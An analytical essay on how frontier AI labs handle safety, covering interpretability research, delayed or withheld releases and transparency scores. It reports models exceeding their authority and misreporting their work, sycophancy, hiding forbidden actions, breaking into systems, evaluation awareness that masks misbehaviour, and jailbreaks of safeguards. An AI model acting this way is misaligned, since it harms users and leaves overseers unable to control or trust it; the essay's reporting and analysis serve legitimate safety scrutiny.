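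The team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It got them to work on large models and reduced the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but it could not say how much the reduction mattered. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had estimated that a model with the activations at one layer replaced by the best available autoencoder reconstruction usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though it is hard to convert the error into computing power accurately.

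Nanda and colleagues expected a classifier built on readable autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than one built on raw activations, but they report that this was mostly false in practical tests. They got similarly poor results when they tried to make a model forget specific knowledge. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

Other researchers had similar trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and found different features. A feature that seemed to represent God could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. The simplest, a linear probe, averages a model's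 activations while it processes one topic, then searches for the resulting direction.

The team's example of useful work used one of these simple methods. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) noted that this subtraction had worked better than more complex methods.

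The team now ties each project to a "proxy task", an objective test of progress toward a safety goal. Reducing evaluation awareness is one such task. The rule protects researchers from working for years on a measure that turns out to mean little, which is roughly what happened with reconstruction error.

Critics think the rule will also stop good research. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that researchers who must show results within ten years will avoid such problems. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers must compare interpretability with black-box methods, which don't have its extra costs. Projects then survive because they beat a simple method at a task, whether or not they explain anything.

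Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the older goal was probably dead and that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. The team's post, though, does not rule out success with enough time and investment.

### Anthropic turns to problems it has now

Anthropic's interpretability team had pursued complete explanations for longer. On December 3, 2026, team researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now favours research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at different levels of abstraction, without always breaking them down into their smallest parts.

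Lindsey attributes this to urgent needs. Monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as more of the reasoning happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team is therefore developing monitors that read activations directly.

Its researchers also investigate incidents. In 2026, Claude models attacked real people's systems and sometimes tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know how the model interpreted its situation when it acted, and its commands alone may not show this. The team also wants to predict how changes in training will affect a model's behaviour, so that Anthropic can prevent some faults instead of tracing them afterwards.

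This work still involves looking inside models. A white-box monitor that caught a hidden plan would serve users better than an elegant diagram of an unimportant circuit. Anthropic has also kept the older tools. In its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), participants in its fellowship programme still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". But when researchers spend a month on an incident, they have a month less to study how models work in general.

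### Why both teams changed course

Commercial pressure could explain the changes. Both teams moved towards work with quicker results, some of which helps a company get a model through its pre-release tests. Researchers may also choose modest projects because they expect little money for larger ones, in which case ambitious research could decline without managers cancelling it. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post quoted a safety researcher who mostly studies cheap measures that AI companies could adopt, "assuming a low budget".

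The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Neither team gives competition as a reason, though employees might hesitate to say so publicly. The Google DeepMind team recommends the same change to academics, who have no products to ship, and credits academics with some of the ideas behind it. Poor results from sparse autoencoders would have given the team a reason to change even if Google had no rivals.

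Failed methods therefore best explain Google DeepMind's decision. The team made a prediction, tested it and got a mostly negative result, and other researchers reported similar disappointments. These results do not prove that the larger goal is impossible. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has since argued that researchers misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in Qwen3-32B, an open model, and estimated that about 90% of these mainly represented one concept.

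Some OpenAI employees hailed this as a historic discovery, while several interpretability researchers were much less enthusiastic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it an important advance but doubts that it will soon make models fully understandable. He also warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two measured different things. If other researchers confirm the result, Google DeepMind will have left the ambitious programme because of a bad method, when a better one was within reach. The result would also be some evidence against the view that markets underfund such research, since Cammarata works at a company with private investors.

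Urgent safety needs are a better explanation in Anthropic's case. Its models had broken into real systems, and the written reasoning that monitors depend on was becoming less informative. A company in that position would move interpretability researchers to these problems even if its long-term research were going well.

But competition may have helped create the urgency. A company that releases a new model every few months has more models to test and more incidents to investigate. Customers' preference for short reasoning also makes models harder to monitor. Urgent work can displace slower research within the safety budget, so Anthropic's 6% could rise even while it spent less on understanding how models work in general.

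Dated records of staff time would help distinguish between these explanations, particularly if they separated long-term research from incident work and product repairs. If commercial pressure is the main cause, long-term research should shrink when a rival takes the lead, even in months without bad results or serious incidents. Refused requests for computing power, like those at OpenAI, would be stronger evidence of commercial pressure. If failed methods are the cause, university groups should have dropped the same projects at about the same time, and company teams should return to them once someone finds a better method. If urgent needs are the cause, researchers should return to long-term work when incidents become rarer and monitors improve.

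Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the reports. This would provide dated figures and prevent some misleading labelling. But their example puts all research that does not make models more capable into a single category, so an auditor could confirm that the category had grown without learning whether any of the growth went to interpretability.

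## What has delayed or stopped releases

How a company responds to a problem found close to launch is better evidence of its priorities than its testing budget, because a company can spend heavily on testing and still release a model that tested badly. Six decisions between April 2025 and September 2026 are public enough to compare.

| Model | What raised the alarm | Who decided | What happened |
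|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed | OpenAI | Launch, then a return to the old version within days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws | Anthropic | Access for selected partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A reported way around Fable's safeguards | US government | Nearly three weeks offline |
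| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government concern about hacking | US government | A small group of approved customers first |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI | A delay, then a launch in stages |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its work | OpenAI | No release |

California's transparency law was in force for all of these decisions except the one about the GPT-4o update. In August 2026 the European Union also gained powers to inspect models before release and restrict their sale, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a disclosure rule as the reason for any of them.

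### The update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong with a model update. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers, for example on whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which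 had kept sycophancy in check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 0.3 higher on clicks. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins once clicks have a weight above one-third, since 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. Two changes that each push the balance a little towards flattery can therefore cause trouble together even if each looks harmless alone.

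OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of real users and compares their reactions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them mostly to track progress, not to block launches.

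OpenAI chose to follow the data rather than its testers' impressions. By Sunday, two days after the rollout, it could see that this was a mistake. That night it changed the instructions the model receives in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B data overrule the testers. The A/B tests could not show that the model was too flattering, because users like flattery. OpenAI also judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just used in training, so a larger test would not have fixed the problem. Overruling testers can be reasonable in other cases, since a company that dropped every update that made a few experts uneasy would ship few improvements.

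OpenAI's account does not mention rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* referred that month to reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which would fit the argument that competition crowds out careful work. More time might not have helped, though, because testers had already noticed that something was wrong but had no power to stop the launch. OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good.

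The withdrawal was easy because OpenAI ran the model on its own machines and still had the old version. A company has less reason to delay a launch it can reverse in a day. OpenAI was more careful in July 2025 with an open-weight model, which anybody can download. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Sam Altman postponed that launch, planned for the following week, to allow more safety tests. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that the company could not take it back.

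### Withheld without a rule

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that before letting staff use an early version widely, the company held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, to get some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using it on February 24, 2026.

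In tests, the model independently found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability could help defenders repair software, but it could also help attackers break in. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

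According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Under the policy, Anthropic had judged the catastrophic risks to be low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes do more than its own rules require. But Anthropic's written policy did not cover the model's most important danger, so another company with the same policy could have released the model without breaking any commitment.

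Anthropic has not said what the decision cost. It launched Fable 5 for general use in June, about two months after announcing the restriction. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported, citing the company's prospectus, that more than 80% of one quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Two months could therefore be a large part of the time when a model earns most of its revenue, though customers could still buy Anthropic's older models in the meantime.

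### Two holds by the US government

On June 12, a few days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order relied on export controls, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of these controls on frontier models.

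The government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic watched a demonstration in which this method found a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

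Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier company could release anything.

Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, but the government made its case hard to assess. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, neither side described any technical changes that had persuaded the government to do so, and the public could not tell whether the order had fixed a serious fault, a minor one or none.

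Two weeks after the order, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim relays reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy made the decision. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", and he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The release was delayed partly because the government had not finished building its own system for testing models. OpenAI complied but said that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

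Hashim thinks it was good that the government acted, even though it had no defined standard for a safe model. A standard matters to companies as well as to the public, because it gives companies a reason to work on the tests they must pass. If officials can stop a launch over a flaw they won't describe, companies learn mainly to stay on good terms with officials.

These holds make a risky launch more expensive, but they don't show that a company would have stopped by itself. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could come again and significantly harm its reputation. The bans also hurt customers. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the government over them, saying they threatened its existence.

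The suspension's effect on Anthropic's sales is hard to see. The whole suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew by 144% over the previous quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Growth slowed in the third quarter, after both models had returned. Lost trust could have contributed, but so could stronger rivals.

### A threshold written in advance

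OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model meets either of these conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached a capability level at which a model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

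OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two new flaws. Working with human experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web file.

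OpenAI had another reason to slow down after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. It paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its defences, held back some of its larger training runs for longer, and restarted a major one on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival did not, at a time when both companies were preparing to sell shares. This is hard to explain if competition always overrides caution, although the breach had given OpenAI an unusually strong reason to look careful.

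On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left tempting security systems within reach. Sol, tested without its normal safeguards, tried to break into them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

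Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was less than four weeks after the August announcement. OpenAI had not published an original launch date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

This is the clearest case of a written threshold slowing a release. Astra's weaker monitorability did not stop the launch. The dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks include cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not a loss of monitorability.

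### A better worker that overstepped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its scope and authority and in telling users about the work it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model also did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations that Jain did not name.

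The model was better than earlier ones at avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. Jain, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. An agent that lacks permission to open a file can stop and ask, which may look lazy, or it can look for another way in, which finishes the job but exceeds its authority.

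OpenAI held back this model because it was worse at respecting limits on its access and reporting its work fully, even though it gave up less easily. Customers notice at once when an agent gives up, but they may never notice that it used a password it should not have or left something out of its report. If companies neglected flaws that customers are unlikely to notice, as the economic argument predicts, OpenAI would have released the model.

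However, these faults were more visible than they had been a year earlier, because people had spent the summer reading about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed new cases of its agents accessing government websites without authorisation and had paused training of its most advanced models, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Another incident involving a new model would have been very damaging.

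OpenAI has not published the test results or estimated the cost of holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The cost was probably modest, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and was still selling as the company's newest model. OpenAI later said it held GPT-6.1 Astra back because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards, though newspapers had reported that OpenAI scrapped the release. The company also said that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, but did not say who made this one.

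In 2026 OpenAI held back a more persistent model because of how the model behaved and reported its work. This is roughly what the company had promised to do after its GPT-4o mistake in 2025, when it launched an update that users liked but testers had doubts about.

### What white-box audits have contributed

As far as the companies have explained these decisions, they based them on how a model behaved when people used or tested it. Anthropic also examines the internal workings of its models before release. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, its researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and the model behaved worse.

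Behavioural tests can't easily produce this evidence. The researchers found misaligned behaviour 8% of the time, but that doesn't show how often customers would see it, because the tests were designed to invite it and changing a model's activations can also confuse the model. Researchers can check for confusion by making random changes of the same size and seeing whether behaviour worsens as much. Anthropic took the result into account and released the model.

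By April 2026, these methods filled about 30 pages of the Mythos Preview system card, roughly a third of its alignment assessment, and Anthropic had extended them to several new questions. Its researchers monitored activations on a large scale in records from the model's training. They studied which internal representations lay behind destructive actions, and how later training affected them. They examined cases where the model had hidden something, such as a way around its permissions. They also measured the model's unstated awareness of being tested and tried suppressing it, as they had with Sonnet 4.5.

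Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of hacking abilities that showed up in ordinary tests, not because of any of this. It concluded that the model was the best aligned it had trained, by essentially every measure it had.

White-box work came closer to changing a product with Claude Opus 4.6. Natural language autoencoders helped researchers repair an early version that answered in the wrong language, although ordinary testing had found the fault first.

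No frontier developer appears to have announced delaying or stopping a release because of a white-box finding alone. In the published cases, such findings informed the decision, but other evidence settled it.

Looking inside a model has helped OpenAI go ahead with a release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations as it runs and check for signs of a cyberattack. These classifiers are among the safeguards OpenAI relies on when it judges a model safe enough to ship. They only have to detect abuse, so OpenAI can use them without being able to explain how the model plans an attack.

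Researchers rarely trust white-box findings alone, which is one reason these findings don't decide releases. They look for behaviour that confirms what they saw inside the model, and if they find it, the behaviour becomes the official reason for the decision. An internal finding could therefore matter more than the published record suggests, for example by helping testers choose what to test.

Test findings can block a release only if somebody has made the release depend on them. GPT-4o's testers noticed a real problem but had no power to stop the release, and interpretability researchers may now be in a similar position. A company could change this by setting a limit in advance, such as not shipping a model if its rate of misaligned behaviour rises above 5% when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. OpenAI has partly done this. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra,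 a new model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, though the company does not say that this evaluation looks at activations.

### Caution that pays

Holding back a model can also help a company commercially. The economist Robert Shiller, whom Hashim quotes, complained that AI leaders call their models dangerously powerful partly because the attention may help to sell them. A restricted launch can attract the same kind of attention. A company short of computing power could not serve every customer anyway, so it loses less by limiting access to a few. Restricting access also makes it harder for rivals to copy a model by training on its answers.

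Both companies' restricted launches could have served these purposes. Customers can take a warning that a model can break into almost any system as a sign that it is very good at programming. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating on September 1 and launched the model two days later as the start of the "AGI era", AGI being AI with the full range of human abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the phased launch with Mythos's and described Astra's as part of OpenAI's attempt to regain the initiative.

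GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of real restraint than Mythos Preview. Describing Mythos Preview as "too powerful to release" flatters the product, while saying that Astra ignored its instructions and then gave a misleading report gives customers no reason to buy it.

Anthropic's share prospectus is some evidence against the idea that talk of danger is mainly advertising. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi thinks the company played down both the danger of its models and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic believed fear was its best sales pitch, it would have had good reason to use more of it on investors. But investors and customers want different things, so a company can stress its models' power to customers while sounding like an ordinary business to shareholders.

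Some precautions cost money but bring little publicity. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to help it detect and study jailbreaks. It said this rule had real costs with customers, and Zvi lists it among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter. Unlike a launch delay, which ends when the model comes out, such a rule can put off customers for as long as it lasts.

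The public record also leaves out some delays and some overridden warnings. A company that quietly spends another month fixing a model gets no credit, because nobody outside knew the planned date. OpenAI confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper had reported it, and there may be similar decisions that no newspaper found. Outsiders learned that OpenAI had overridden its testers' doubts about GPT-4o after users noticed the result and the company explained itself. If users don't notice a model's fault, a company can override the same kind of doubt without anyone outside hearing about it.

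## What outsiders can check about a closed company's models

To check a company's claim about its model, outsiders need the model, tests and data that the company used, and enough computing power to repeat the work. With most frontier models, they can get only the answers that any customer can buy.

Closed analysis methods make checking even harder. For example, outsiders can't repeat the experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse after Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested. A university team could write similar tests and run them on the unmodified model. But it couldn't suppress that awareness, because changing the model's activations requires access to its weights, which Anthropic hasn't released.

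Outsiders also can't see how many things a company tried before it found the result it published. Suppose a new safeguard does nothing, and each test of it has a 1 in 20 chance of showing an improvement by luck. A company that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one good result (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it publishes only a good result, readers may think the safeguard works because they can't see the other tests.

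There is no sign that Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5. A company has little reason to invent a result that makes its product look worse, so outsiders can reasonably give more weight to unflattering findings, even when they can't reproduce them.

### A claim about GPT-5.5's safeguards

The many claims about safeguards in system cards are especially hard to check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it relied on safeguards to make the model refuse dangerous hacking requests from everyone except people vetted under its Trusted Access programme. After the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards, OpenAI changed them. According to Transformer, OpenAI then said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launched version blocked all verified, high-severity jailbreaks for hacking.

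| Part of the claim | What someone would need to check it | Can a reader do this? |
|---|---|---|
| The testers attacked the same version that OpenAI launched | The safeguards' settings during the tests and at launch | No |
| The jailbreaks they had found no longer worked | The jailbreaks themselves | No |
| "Verified" and "high-severity" covered every jailbreak that mattered | All the testers' results, including those OpenAI left out of the count | No |
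| The public version resists attack | Skill, time and permission to attack it | Partly |

The answer in the last row is "partly" because an outsider can disprove that part of the claim but can't prove it. One working jailbreak would show that the safeguards fail, while a failed attempt shows only that one person didn't find a jailbreak.

The UK institute had expert staff and OpenAI's cooperation, which ordinary readers lack, yet it could not properly test the final version. OpenAI's claim could still be true. Transformer notes that the new safeguards may well be strong, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

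### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies' openness that researchers have repeated over several years. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as its training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including tests and risk thresholds. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and whether the company reports misuse.

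Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points. The final scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and the companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
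| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down). The researchers had also made the index harder, so the fall doesn't by itself show that companies became less open. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and 9 were unchanged. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", whereas in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

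Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also scores four companies that the index had not covered before: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Part of the decline in scores is real, however. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released its flagship model Llama 4 without a technical report, and Google was very late with the documents for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, Mistral's from 55 to 18, and OpenAI's by 14 points. Amazon lost only 2 points, so stricter criteria alone are unlikely to explain such large differences between companies.

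Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted (74%) prepared a report on their own practices. In 2025, only 7 of 23 (30%) agreed to. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The fall is smaller among the nine companies scored in both years. All nine prepared reports in 2024, and all but Mistral and Anthropic did in 2025.

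For those two and four others, the researchers searched for public information themselves. This probably lowered the scores, because companies that write their own reports often disclose things for the first time. In 2024, those companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses score highest on transparency. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon earned about five times as many points as the other companies for disclosing what goes into their models. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy, which would support the view that the market rewards openness when buyers demand it. Companies that release their models' weights also score higher on average, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release weights and average only 30. Researchers can download a model's weights and study its activations, but the weights don't show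 what data the company used or what its internal tests found.

The largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all score in the middle for openness. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. This does not fit the unravelling argument, under which the companies with the best products should be the most eager to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for information about what goes into a model.

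No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer. Companies publish many test results, but outsiders often can't repeat the tests because the companies don't release the code and prompts.

The transparency index measures how much a company discloses, not whether its claims are true or its models are good. It also provides little information about explainability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track explainability over time. That report still cites the 2025 transparency results, and no 2026 edition of the transparency index appears to have come out by early December 2026. The latest scores therefore describe models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude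 4.

### Reasoning that only the company can read

One indicator in the 2025 index covers whether users can see the intermediate text a model produces before its answer. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Rivals can train their own models on the text that another company's model produces, which is called distillation. A full chain of thought is especially useful for this because it shows how the model works through a problem. Transformer reported in April 2026 that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, said the US had evidence of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by China against American models.

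Hiding a model's reasoning from customers may also help keep that reasoning honest. If customers could read it, the company would have an incentive to train the model to sound polite and sensible in its reasoning too. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that too much training of this kind teaches a model to hide its intentions.

When a company shows only a summary of a model's chain of thought, outsiders lose one of the best ways to check the model's behaviour. OpenAI searched GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought to measure how often the model mentioned being tested. A customer who sees only a summary can't repeat that count or tell whether the summary left out something important. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from 2025, suggests that a company could reduce this problem by showing the raw text to approved researchers while keeping it from ordinary users.

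### Safety research that stays inside the company

The essay is mainly about "safety hoarding", in which an AI company delays or avoids publishing important safety research for commercial reasons. A company might keep a method secret so that it can advertise the safest model, or comply with a future law before its rivals can. It might also withhold a method that works but is too expensive to use, so that critics don't ask why it isn't using it.

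A reader who commented on the essay argued that customers would not pay more for a model that made a global catastrophe slightly less likely, because everyone shares that benefit and each customer gets only a tiny part of it. If this is right, companies have most reason to keep secret the methods that also make a product more reliable, such as ways to stop a model cheating on its tasks. They have less reason to keep secret methods that only prevent catastrophes, but also less reason to develop them.

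The evidence that companies withhold safety research comes mostly from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company did more safety work than people assumed but published little of it. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said the company published most of its research on extreme risks, though an average colleague might face more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. A third former employee said it was much harder to publish work on a policy problem without also offering a solution.

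The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication and required researchers to convince several members of staff to approve them. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. This embargo is clearly commercial, although it isn't aimed specifically at safety research. Six months is a long time in this market, where a company may release and replace a new model before a paper about the previous one appears.

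One Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, and another said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish. Both said that not everything gets published, partly because writing up research takes time.

These accounts show that companies hold back some safety research, but not that they do so mainly for profit. The essay itself says that innocent explanations may be enough. All three companies have published research that reflects badly on their own models. For example, OpenAI published Baker's warning about training on the chain of thought, and Anthropic published results in which Claude blackmailed people in tests. A commenter complained that many news articles then singled out Claude for attack, although Anthropic had disclosed the problem itself. If companies expect that reaction, they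 have a reason to withhold similar results.

### Why self-driving car companies withhold crash data

Better evidence that companies treat safety knowledge as a commercial asset comes from the self-driving car industry. In April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues published an interview study of why companies in that industry rarely share crash data. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that the interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, not a public good. One said that "the data is the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market.

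The interviewees also worried that the data would give rivals clues about how a company's driving software learns, because it shows how the company collects, stores and labels its recordings. An AI company that published full records of its agents' failures could have the same problem, since the records might reveal its tools, instructions and training methods.

Secrecy makes companies repeat each other's work. One interviewee described large numbers of autonomous cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data. Secrecy may also leave one company's cars exposed to a danger that another company has already learned to handle.

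A self-driving car company usually can't put its cars on the road until it has shown that they are safe, so a safety method can directly affect when the company starts earning money. An AI company can sell a chatbot without passing any such test, which makes exclusive safety research less valuable to it. AI companies today could therefore hoard safety research less than self-driving car companies do, and hoard more of it if governments start to require proof of safety.

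Sandhaus and colleagues proposed that companies share the data that is essential for safety and keep private the data that mainly reveals their designs. They also suggested reimbursing companies for some of the cost of collecting data, and using universities as intermediaries.

### When secrecy is reasonable

Publishing some information would do harm. A working jailbreak could help a criminal use a model that is already on sale. Details of a company's monitoring could help attackers or a misaligned model avoid it. Research into how a model works may reveal how to make it more capable, which would help rivals that take fewer precautions.

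Publication can also affect later models. Companies train them on text from the internet, which includes papers about AI systems that lie or resist being switched off. The researcher Alex Turner warns that models may learn from such texts that AIs behave this way, an effect he calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". He doesn't think people should stop writing about the danger, but suggests that developers filter these texts out of the training data.

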